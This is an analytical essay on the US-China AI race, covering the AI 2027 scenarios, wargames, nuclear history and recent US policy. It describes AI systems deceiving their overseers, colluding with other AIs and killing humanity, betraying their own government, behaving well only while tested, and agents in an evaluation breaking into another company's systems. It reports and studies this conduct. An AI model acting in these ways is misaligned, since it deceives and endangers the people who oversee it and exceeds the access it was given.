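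By February 2028 OpenBrain is slightly ahead again. Its model is aligned and speeds up its AI research 200-fold, compared with 150-fold for DeepCent's. American cyberattacks slow Chinese progress by 40%. The President decides to try to win outright. In July DeepCent's AI secretly offers to betray China in exchange for resources in space, and OpenBrain's AI accepts. Both governments sign a public peace treaty, but only the American side knows about the private deal behind it. In 2030 China's AI helps protesters overthrow the Communist Party.

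| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| China's distance behind | Two months at the vote, three a month later | Two months at the vote, none by December, slightly behind by February |
| What American leaders know | Inconclusive evidence at the vote, then only what Agent-5 lets them see | The same evidence at the vote, then clear proof that Agent-4 was deceiving them |
| How the rivalry ends | Misaligned AI systems make peace with each other, and their joint successor kills everyone | China's AI betrays its government and the United States becomes dominant |

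The committee has the same evidence in both endings, and only two of its ten members vote differently. Its members have to decide whether to slow down before they know whether Agent-4 is dangerous, because they can find out only by slowing down. The slowdown takes about two months and uses up the whole two-month lead.

Slowing down doesn't end the race, however. OpenBrain can give up its lead because the government can give it other companies' chips. In April 2028 some researchers beg for more time to check that a new superintelligence is aligned, but OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is close behind. The AI turns out to be aligned, but OpenBrain takes a serious risk by going ahead before it knows this.

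China asks for a mutual slowdown in both endings, but the United States refuses in one and the talks fail in the other. Neither ending shows the two governments negotiating limits and enforcing them without relying on superintelligent AI.

### Which events depend on China

OpenBrain would probably have automated AI research even without a Chinese competitor, because it also wants to beat other American companies. Agent-4's misalignment comes from its training, so it would still have to be solved if there were no race with China. Competition between American companies also leads OpenBrain to release Agent-3-mini, which lets outsiders see how capable the company's systems have become.

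Rivalry with China explains most of the government's choices in the scenario. After China steals an OpenBrain model, the government responds by involving the military in the company's security. The White House is determined to continue AI development despite public opposition because it fears losing to China. When the trailing American companies ask for rules that would slow OpenBrain, the President supports OpenBrain. The armed forces believe China is building weapons that only AI can counter, so they later remove people from some military decisions.

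The vote on Agent-4 would have been very different without DeepCent, OpenBrain's Chinese rival. OpenBrain's nearest American competitors are about six months behind, releasing systems in July 2027 that are close to what OpenBrain had in January. The government could order all the American companies to pause together. OpenBrain's leaders might still object because they would lose money and influence, but they could not argue that a pause would give China the lead.

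The theft of Agent-2 matters almost as much as the rivalry. DeepCent is six months behind before the theft and two months behind when the committee votes. Had the lag stayed at six months, the same slowdown would have left the United States four months ahead. Without Agent-2 to help with its research, DeepCent would probably have fallen further behind, which might have given the committee even more time. A reader who doubts that China could steal the model therefore has reason to doubt that the committee would face such a hard choice, even if AI research speeds up as the story describes.

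A failed theft could still have worsened the rivalry. DeepCent would have gained nothing, but American officials would have learned that China was trying to steal their best model and might have retaliated.

### How plausible is the theft?

In AI 2027, China steals Agent-2 after spending years placing spies in OpenBrain, while Russia tries and fails because it started too late. DeepCent then has to get Agent-2 running efficiently. Six months later, DeepCent is still progressing at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips.

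The scenario depends on China stealing Agent-2 at the right time. A theft a year earlier would have given DeepCent a much weaker model, and new security measures might have stopped one a few months later. But DeepCent could still have closed part of the gap without Agent-2, because an earlier theft could have provided useful methods and Chinese spies continue to send home algorithmic secrets after February.

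OpenBrain's security is weak because of the commercial race as well as the national one. Its managers refuse protections that would slow research, which makes the theft easier, and the theft gives them a closer competitor. Stronger security early in the story might have slowed OpenBrain somewhat, but it would also have made a later pause much less risky.

### The Chinese side of the story

The scenario describes American decisions in more detail than Chinese ones. American officials disagree about nationalisation, question OpenBrain about safety and eventually split 6–4. In China, the leader changes his mind in mid-2026, and that alone is enough to reorganise the whole industry. The scenario mentions hawks and doves in the Party but explains little about what evidence convinces the leader or how private companies respond.

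No such merger of Chinese AI companies had become public by autumn 2026, and Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. The merger matters to the rest of the plot because it gives DeepCent its chips and creates the secure site that survives American cyberattacks. If Chinese companies were still competing with one another, China might steal Agent-2 but have much more trouble using it.

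AI 2027 portrays both the United States and China as aggressors. China seeks an arms control agreement before the vote, while it is behind, and does so again in both endings. The United States prefers to keep its advantage. A weaker power has an obvious reason to want a pause, so China's offers could be sincere, but they aren't evidence that it would accept the same limits if it were winning.

The endings treat the two countries less equally on safety. In the slowdown ending, China's leaders suspect their AI is misaligned but choose a quick fix because they can't slow down without falling further behind. American leaders make the same mistake in the race ending. Only the United States aligns its AI in either ending, and it does so with far more computing power and many more alignment experts than China has.

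### Whether the story could encourage a race

Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of an AI race can help start one. According to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, but that doesn't show that the scenario changed his views or American policy.

A reader in government could draw opposite lessons from AI 2027. The race ending suggests that hurrying leads to disaster. But in the slowdown ending, the United States concentrates its computing power in one project, sabotages China, refuses to settle for a compromise and wins. Someone who already wanted American dominance could treat this as a plan that works.

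The same ending could alarm a Chinese official, because in it an American AI and a disloyal Chinese one bring down China's government. The official might conclude that China should build superintelligence first. The story could instead convince both sides not to trust their own AI systems, since China's AI betrays its makers in both endings.

*AI 2027* states that its scenario isn't advice, which answers the charge that it recommends a race, but officials can still use the story however they choose. Its preference for slowing down is easier to miss than the American victory in the story. *AI 2027* also invites people to write competing scenarios and offers prizes for the best ones, which could reduce the influence of any single version of events.

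### The timeline and the authors' own grading

The title *AI 2027* led many readers to think the team confidently expected superintelligence in 2027. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a forum post, calls the forecast "way off" and predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of that year. METR's finding that model improvement at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed counts against this prediction, but "meaningfully" is vague enough that the prediction could still be defended as correct.

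Kokotajlo and his co-authors reply that when they published, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their median forecasts were later. These views are compatible because the later years combined can be more likely than 2027, even if no single one is. The story reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, meaning an AI that can do any coding task as well as the best company engineer but much faster and more cheaply. Lifland's median date for this at publication was 2030.

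In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) scores each numerical prediction by pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted. They estimated the overall pace at about 0.65 and judged most of the non-numerical predictions to be on schedule.

The results varied widely. The team had expected the best score on a test of programming skill to reach 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue rose to about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted. A simple average of all the predictions puts progress at 0.75 times the predicted pace, but nearly half of them were about computing power, and the team preferred to give that subject less weight.

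AI Futures Project also found that AI was speeding up research less than it had expected. In a reply to a reader, it explained that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high. After the scenario appeared, METR found in an experiment that experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools.

This part of the forecast may since have come closer to reality. In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. A simple reading of METR's figures for Anthropic suggests that AI made the company's models improve about 1.7 times as fast. The two numbers measure different things, and METR's covers only one company, but they aren't evidence that the scenario was wildly wrong about 2026.

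The grading also shows that American companies were closer together than in the scenario, with the leader at most two months ahead of the next company rather than three to nine. If the gap were still that small in late 2027, OpenBrain would lose its lead to an American competitor about as quickly as to DeepCent if it paused, and commercial rivalry alone would be a stronger reason not to pause.

The AI 2027 team used its 0.65 figure to revise the scenario's dates. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would happen about 32 to 49 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so it moved the dates further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

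Their personal forecasts were later still. In February 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding was 2029, with superintelligence about a year later. Lifland's was the early 2030s, with superintelligence about two years later.

The length of the transition from automated coding to superintelligence affects the rivalry more than its start date. In *AI 2027* the transition takes nine months, so a two-month lead is more than a fifth of it. If it took two years, the same lead would be about a twelfth. DeepCent would then trail by much less in capability, and both governments would have more time to notice what was happening and negotiate.

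### AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's next major scenario, was published in July 2026 and sets out the kind of agreement missing from both endings of *AI 2027*. It is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The plan would slow research, require AI companies to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries.

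Both governments could gain from such a delay. A lag of a few months puts the follower further behind when AI is greatly speeding up research, so a mutual slowdown would limit how far China's AI fell behind, even if China stayed the same number of months behind. The United States would give up some of its advantage but gain time to make sure it could control its own AI.

Each side would still worry that the other was cheating. AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project in its scenario would have less than a 10% chance of staying hidden and advancing quickly enough to win, and so would not be worth attempting. A reader objected that China might sign the agreement and run a secret project anyway, because it would benefit from slowing the United States even if the project failed.

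This objection is stronger if the United States slows down more than China does. If inspectors held both countries to the same pace, China would also give up progress, and being caught cheating could end an agreement that protected it from falling further behind. But an American government might reject a treaty that helped China this way, even if China fully complied.

Friedman's main objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* is that a shared danger doesn't settle which country should be ahead. Plan A would give China access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a place near the front. Friedman thinks these are the terms Washington would be least likely to accept. But Beijing would see a treaty that preserved a decisive American lead as an attempt to contain China.

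In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the American lead doesn't protect the United States from its own AI, which suggests one reason for Washington to compromise. An American president would have to believe this danger was real before giving up part of the lead to reduce it. In a comment on the plan, another reader doubts that politicians would link AI and China, because most of them regard the two as entirely separate issues.

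## Wargames and past arms races

The *AI 2027* team and other organisations run tabletop exercises about advanced AI, often with officials and researchers as players. These exercises show what people choose when a rival seems close to AGI, but the organisers decide much of what happens and nobody suffers for a bad choice. Governments made comparable decisions in the nuclear arms race, with real weapons and enemies.

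### What players did

In Intelligence Rising, players act as the United States, China and AI companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop radically transformative AI. The game began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and gained stricter rules a year later. Its facilitators oversaw 43 games in about four years, up to July 2024. They repeatedly saw teams negotiate international agreements and then struggle to make them hold. They concluded that AI races are destabilising and that cooperation is crucial for avoiding catastrophe.

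These conclusions come from the facilitators' memories. An independent party held structured interviews with the facilitators, but people still recall dramatic games more easily than dull ones.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within about an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

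RAND runs a larger series called "Day After AGI". According to RAND, each game takes two hours, and the players act as the committee of senior officials that advises the US president on national security. Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that the number of runs is now in the hundreds.

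Two Moonshots is the scenario closest to a US-China race. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes it after six runs. Players first learn from American intelligence that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the next turn, an American company says it has already crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

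The players had to judge whether either claim was believable. Many wanted to speed up American AI with public investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving laboratories access to classified data. But they disagreed about how far to go. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to accelerate American progress or obstruct China's, while those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with China.

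Predd and colleagues found that players who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. These players were also more willing to consider steps that could destabilise relations with China. This fits the argument that the prospect of a decisive lead would make states race, but it doesn't show that the belief alone caused the choice, because players who already distrusted China may have been more inclined to believe in a lasting advantage.

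Players in RAND's wargames had different priorities when the scenario did not start with a Chinese project. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of Robot Insurgency, in which rogue AI agents launch a cyberattack. Players wanted faster analysis of AI and cyber incidents, tougher critical infrastructure and a response plan prepared in advance. Another *Infinite Potential* report (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten runs of Viral Uplift, a biological threat scenario, with 119 participants. It proposes better monitoring of how dangerous AI spreads, early warning of outbreaks and stronger intelligence work. Most of these measures would protect the United States without putting it further ahead in AI.

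### How the rules shape the result

None of these games gives a reliable rate at which rivals would race, cooperate or use force. RAND's summary of Two Moonshots describes the players' disagreement but doesn't give the number on each side, and six runs would be too few for a precise figure anyway. If 39% of all such groups would choose cooperation, six groups would still all choose to race about one time in twenty.

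The organisers' choices limit what these wargames can show more than the small numbers do. In Intelligence Rising, every team starts out wanting transformative AI, so the game can't test whether governments would want it badly enough to race. In the Paris game, the risk of invasion rose because the moderator judged that a chip blockade would provoke China. That judgement may be sensible, but it isn't evidence of how Beijing would react.

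In Two Moonshots, China has already decided to race before the players make their first choice. The players all act as American officials, so they cannot negotiate with China to find out whether it would accept a deal. They also have two hours for a decision that a real government might debate for weeks, which could make quick, forceful options more attractive.

In some exercises, participants play China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an exercise about a crisis over Chinese development of AGI. Participants played China, the CIA, the State Department and other American agencies, and had to decide how to verify intelligence and what response would be proportionate.

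*Red Kraken*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a wargame about a cyber crisis set in 2027. Members of two US House committees played the US government, and an AI agent played China's. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The agent may be good at imitating Chinese hacking, but its training included far less about when China's leaders would choose to negotiate.

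A wargame's script can also bring players close to war when they are trying to avoid it. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* includes an account by a participant who played a Chinese general in a wargame run by Stanford University's Hoover Institution in autumn 2025. The Chinese side took a cautious approach to military AI. A few days later in the story, an AI-enabled system malfunctioned and fired on an American ship, killing some of the people on board. The United States began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy, and the two countries came close to all-out war. The game is useful for studying how leaders respond to an accident, but it isn't evidence that the players wanted to fight.

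Two wargames run by the AI Futures Project suggest that it matters a great deal whether the country in the lead is the one that wants to stop AI development, though two games prove little. According to one player, the American leadership in one game was competent and very worried about AI, and it led an international pause that kept humans in control. In the other, China had that attitude instead, while the other players behaved more as people expect them to. China had much less leverage, and the AI systems won easily.

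A better test would change only how long players expect the lead to last. Organisers could tell half the groups that rivals would catch up within four months and the other half that they never would. If only the second half raced, the expectation of a lasting lead would be a likely cause. The same method could test what leads players to use force. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, recommends an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

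### The Manhattan Project

The American atomic bomb project began because scientists feared a German bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard. It warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and hinted that Germany was interested. Germany did have a research programme, but its officials had decided against a full-scale effort to build a bomb by mid-1942, when the United States was just beginning its own.

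In late 1944 an American intelligence mission found German scientific papers in Strasbourg that showed how little progress Germany had made toward an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when he learned that Germany had given up, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its first bomb ten weeks later. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, later testified that its staff had never worked harder to speed up the project than after the surrender.

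The project continued after the fear that had helped to start it was found to be mistaken. By then it had other purposes. The United States was still at war with Japan, and General Leslie Groves, the project's director, later said he had regarded the Soviet Union as the enemy almost from the time he took charge. The government had also spent close to $2 billion.

The Manhattan Project shows how badly a country can misjudge its lead. American scientists believed they might be behind Germany in building an atomic bomb when they were years ahead. The mistake lasted partly because secrecy kept each side from seeing the other's progress. Better intelligence in 1942 might have removed the original reason for hurrying, although the United States would still have been at war with Japan.

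The same thing could happen with AI. If the United States started a crash programme because it feared a Chinese one, as a 2024 proposal for an AGI "Manhattan Project" envisaged, proof that China had no such programme might come too late to change the decision. Commerce would also make AI development harder to stop than the atomic bomb project, which had only one buyer and which President Truman could have ended with an order. American AI companies have customers and investors who would want better models even if China gave up.

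The bomb's makers could also calculate whether the worst accident they imagined would happen. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe calculated that it would not, and later work supported him. AI developers have no comparable calculation to show that a new system will stay under control. Unlike a bomb, a capable AI might also work out what its inspectors want to see, then behave well during tests and differently afterwards.

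### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American officials began to fear a "missile gap". An intelligence estimate of August 1958 judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles in 1961, or 1962 at the latest, but in 1961 it had only four ready for use.

The estimate described how many missiles Soviet industry could produce, which officials and politicians easily confused with how many it would produce. Soviet secrecy made the real number hard to check. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who wanted the United States to think his country was stronger than it was, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy then made the supposed missile gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election.

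Satellite photographs corrected the error, and by September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The fear had created political support for a large force, and the armed services had wanted even more.

The follower's reaction was also dangerous. In October 1961 the American government announced that it was well ahead, which exposed Khrushchev's bluff. The next year he secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for having so few that could reach the United States from Soviet territory. Accurate information thus reassured the leader but also made the follower aware that its weakness was known, and openness about a large lead in AI could do the same.

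During the missile gap, the United States believed it was behind the Soviet Union when it was ahead, which supports Mueller's point, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that leaders' expectations matter even when they are wrong. American officials could make a similar error if they assume that Chinese companies are about to build the AI they could build if they had unlimited chips.

AI would be harder to assess than missiles, because a missile on a launch pad has an obvious purpose, while a satellite image of a data centre reveals little about what the chips inside are doing. But as long as AI companies sell their best models, rivals have better evidence of a company's ability than Khrushchev's speeches gave of the Soviet arsenal.

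### Espionage and the American monopoly

The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years, until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. American officials had expected this monopoly to last longer. Groves had thought the Soviet Union might need up to 20 years to build a bomb, partly because he believed it lacked good uranium ore. Just weeks before the Soviet test, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date.

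Espionage explains some of the error. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years, so without it the American monopoly might have lasted five or six years.

Secrecy hid the Manhattan Project from Americans more successfully than from the Soviet Union. Soviet intelligence had reports on the project years before Truman, who learned the details only when he became president in April 1945. Congress had approved much of the money without knowing what it was for. Foreign spies could likewise know more about a secret AI project than the legislators who are supposed to oversee it.

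Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a bomb design, but it still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium, which took most of the four years. A thief who copied model weights would have the finished product. A shortage of chips might still limit the thief, much as a shortage of uranium limited the Soviet Union. But Groves's mistake is a warning against relying on this, since Soviet teams found more than 100 tons of uranium in occupied Germany and opened new mines.

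The United States could not dictate terms even when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. It had only nine bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948, the year the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The United States took years to turn its lead in design into a lead in usable weapons. With AI, this delay would probably be shorter for cyberattacks than for physical weapons.

If AI progressed ten times as fast, four years of ordinary progress would take less than five months, and the one or two years that espionage saved would shrink to between five and ten weeks. Investigators identified Fuchs only after the Soviet test. If the American government took as long to detect the theft, it would learn of it long after the lead had gone.

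### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative, proposed to the United Nations a plan for international control of atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous operation, from uranium mines to large reactors. No country would be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working.

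The Soviet Union instead wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs first and set up controls later. Each side's plan put the larger initial risk on the other. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its bomb programme while the United States kept its weapons. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its advantage before anyone could check for cheating. The UN's atomic commission approved Baruch's plan that December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet agreement the plan went no further.

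Both governments' expectations about the American lead made a deal less attractive. American officials who expected a long monopoly saw little need for concessions. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945 and had Fuchs's information, so he had reason to think he could catch up. Even if a deal had eliminated every bomb, only the Americans would have known from experience how to make one. An AI agreement that froze progress while the United States was ahead would put China in a position similar to the Soviet Union's.

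Trust was also low, and historians disagree about whether either government seriously wanted the plan to succeed. The plan's failure therefore does not show that control was technically impossible.

Civilian uses made atomic weapons hard to control because a reactor that produces electricity can also produce material for bombs. Baruch proposed international ownership to solve this problem. At the time, governments controlled almost all atomic facilities, and there was no nuclear power industry to take over. AI already runs on privately owned chips that millions of customers use every day, so international ownership would face far more opposition, and inspectors would have far more to check.

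The danger of losing control of AI could also slow the race. In 1946 each government mainly feared the other's bombs and felt safer with its own. If both governments believed that their own AI might escape control, each would have a reason to stop that did not depend on trusting its rival. That fear would have to outweigh the fear of coming second, as in RAND's games, where the players who stressed safety were the ones willing to make a deal.

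The United States and the Soviet Union eventually agreed on limits. They set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and first limited their long-range missiles in 1972. By then each had weapons that could survive an attack and satellites that could count most of the other's launchers. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, draws on this period to argue for moving quickly to détente based on AI arms control. He describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between the United States and China, and thinks that easing the second would reduce the pressure on companies to act ruthlessly.

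The history of nuclear arms control supports his hope that bitter rivals can make agreements, but it gives little reason to expect them quickly. Seventeen years passed between Baruch's proposal and the test ban, and it took a near-disaster to bring the two sides together. An intelligence explosion might leave governments only months to negotiate, and if they waited to start until an AI had escaped control, it could be too late.

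## What the US government and US companies have done

American leaders regularly call AI a race with China that the United States must win. These statements alone are weak evidence that the country is racing, because they can also help politicians oppose laws and companies win contracts. How leaders acted when racing required a sacrifice is more informative. A country racing to superintelligence would keep its best chips from its rival and avoid delaying its own laboratories. Since 2024, the United States has sometimes done this and sometimes done the opposite.

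### Plans to win

The most explicit official call for a race came in 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed an AGI "Manhattan Project", a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall et al.). The commission only advises Congress. In its next annual report, it asked Congress to set a goal of being first in quantum computing by 2030.

In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, which calls for lighter regulation, faster permits for data centres and more exports of American AI to allies. The plan also asks federal agencies to test leading models for national security risks, and sets no deadline for AGI. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, count only two mentions of China in the plan and complain that it lacks geopolitical perspective.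 They want the United States to develop AI as quickly as possible, so they would have welcomed a plan for an all-out race.

In November 2025 President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, comparing its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The order directs the Department of Energy to link the national laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data and train AI for research in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. The mission aims to speed up science, not to build AGI, although better chip design could indirectly speed up AI research.

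Private companies pay for most American AI development. In January 2025 Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre venture between OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. Dodge and Hochberg say that spending has lagged far behind the announcement, though they acknowledge that an AI model wrote most of the section containing this claim. The investors expect to earn their money back from customers, so even full spending would not show that fear of China motivated them.

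### What leaders said about slowing down

Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The administration's language became harsher in September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports that Trump called the warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China, and wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they be American than Chinese.

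Democrats wanted House Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess so that Congress could pass AI safeguards. He responded that rushing rules into law would mean losing the race to China. Johnson may have believed this, but he could have given the same answer if he only wanted his members at home campaigning before November's elections.

These leaders rarely explained what winning would mean. At a conference in September 2025, the White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan said that the United States needed a "metric for winning", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Officials and executives there agreed that the country had to win, but disagreed about how strictly to regulate AI and whether to sell advanced chips to China. Their answers depend on the kind of race they have in mind. A country would want to sell its chips widely if it were competing for market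 share, but keep them from its rival if it were racing to superintelligence.

### How companies promoted the race narrative

Technology companies helped spread the idea of a race. *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues, traces how the industry used that idea to seek military contracts, export controls and lighter regulation. One of the four summarises the work in Transformer, in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The summary compares executives' testimony, advertisements and essays from 2017 onwards with the policies and contracts that came later, and traces the careers and funding that linked companies, think tanks and government.

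In 2017 the Chinese government set out a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate about Facebook's Cambridge Analytica data scandal, warned that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the armed forces, urged the Pentagon to spend more because of China. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million contract in 2022.

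Some Biden administration officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to have it would gain lasting dominance. They concentrated on denying China advanced chips. Aschenbrenner made a similar case in *Situational Awareness* and soon afterwards started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. Transformer puts the fund's size at more than $1.5 billion.

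This history shows that companies benefited from the race narrative, but not that their lobbying caused the policies. The Pentagon might have asked for more money anyway after reading China's plan. A study of statements about China also cannot show how often the same companies got what they wanted without mentioning China. The summary's author discloses that Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which the article names as one of the influences on Biden's policy.

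Aschenbrenner's investments give him a reason to exaggerate the race, but they don't affect whether a stolen model would help China, and he may still be right. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, argues that talk of an arms race wins American AI companies support from their own government and possibly from others. That helps explain why the arms race argument is popular, but it doesn't show whether the argument is correct.

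US companies cite competition with China for different purposes. Anthropic cites it to support export controls, which reduce Nvidia's sales. Other companies cite it to oppose regulation that Anthropic supports. Profit can explain why each company talks about a race, but it can't explain which companies the government listens to.

### Rules withdrawn or blocked because of China

On 21 May 2026, Trump cancelled an order on AI and cybersecurity about three hours before he was due to sign it. He explained to reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. Under a leaked draft, companies could choose to let the government and selected partners examine their most powerful models before release, to find and fix software weaknesses. The draft expressly ruled out compulsory licensing.

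*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on the industry's worry that voluntary review could become licensing in practice, slow American development and give China the lead. Another source gave a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation". If so, he might have cancelled the order even without competition from China.

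On 2 June, 12 days after the cancellation, Trump signed a similar order that allows the government to vet models for up to a month before release, according to Fortune's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). Frazier and Rozenshtein discuss a 90-day window in the earlier version, so the objections may have shortened the review by two months without preventing it.

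Reviewing models before release also does little to slow automated research, because a company can keep using a model internally while officials examine it. The company would lose some sales and get customer feedback later, but the model could still help build its successor. The argument about competition with China would have been stronger against a rule that delayed training.

Some officials who feared China opposed the order, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted Trump to sign it. A month later, he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). He evidently thought the US could check its models and still stay ahead.

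The administration has also cited the rivalry as a reason to oppose state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump argued that American companies were in a race with adversaries and needed freedom to innovate, and he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI regulations in court. But in the summer of 2026, parts of the administration were alarmed by the newest models and came to support a loose federal framework for releasing them, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington*.

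### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Anthropic and OpenAI have made their safety commitments depend partly on what their competitors do. Anthropic used to promise to stop developing more powerful models if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped that promise for cases in which it lacks a significant lead over competitors. Since April 2025, OpenAI's equivalent policy has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

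Anthropic's policy is direct evidence that competition can make a company less willing to stop. But Anthropic's closest competitors are American, so the policy could keep it from pausing even if every Chinese laboratory closed.

In public, Anthropic puts more emphasis on China. In September 2026 an interviewer asked Sarah Heck, its head of public policy, how the company would approach regulation if Democrats won Congress. She answered that the United States needed to stay in the lead, because "you cannot do safety from second place" (Los Angeles Times).

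### Selling chips to China

The US government's decisions on chip exports are the least consistent with a race to superintelligence. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and later issued a broader rule limiting exports to most of the world. The Trump administration cancelled the broader rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, arguing that it would have stifled American innovation. In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

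By May 2026 the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip, according to Lawder of Reuters. Treasury Secretary Bessent said he had not known about the approvals and that the Commerce Department makes such decisions. He probably would have known if the government had regarded these chips as the key to world dominance.

A government that expected a lead of a few months to be decisive would have little reason to sell its rival chips for running more automated AI researchers. But chips approved for sale may not be delivered, and a small number would change the balance very little. The approvals show that Washington was willing to risk part of its lead for other benefits, but they don't show how much of the lead it gave up.

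Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the change in policy partly to American technology companies that wanted to sell more abroad and to signs that the restrictions had encouraged Chinese innovation. The administration now wants other countries to adopt American chips, data storage and models as a package. This makes sense in a race for market share, since a Chinese company that buys chips from Nvidia has less need to buy them from Huawei.

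People who expect a race to superintelligence object strongly. Anthropic warns that if authoritarians won, it would be no consolation that they used American computing power. Dodge and Hochberg reject Anthropic's hopes for international limits but agree on this point, and they want strict controls on chips, cloud services and software.

### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare for new capabilities.

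OpenAI added in August that it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and had delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic said that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

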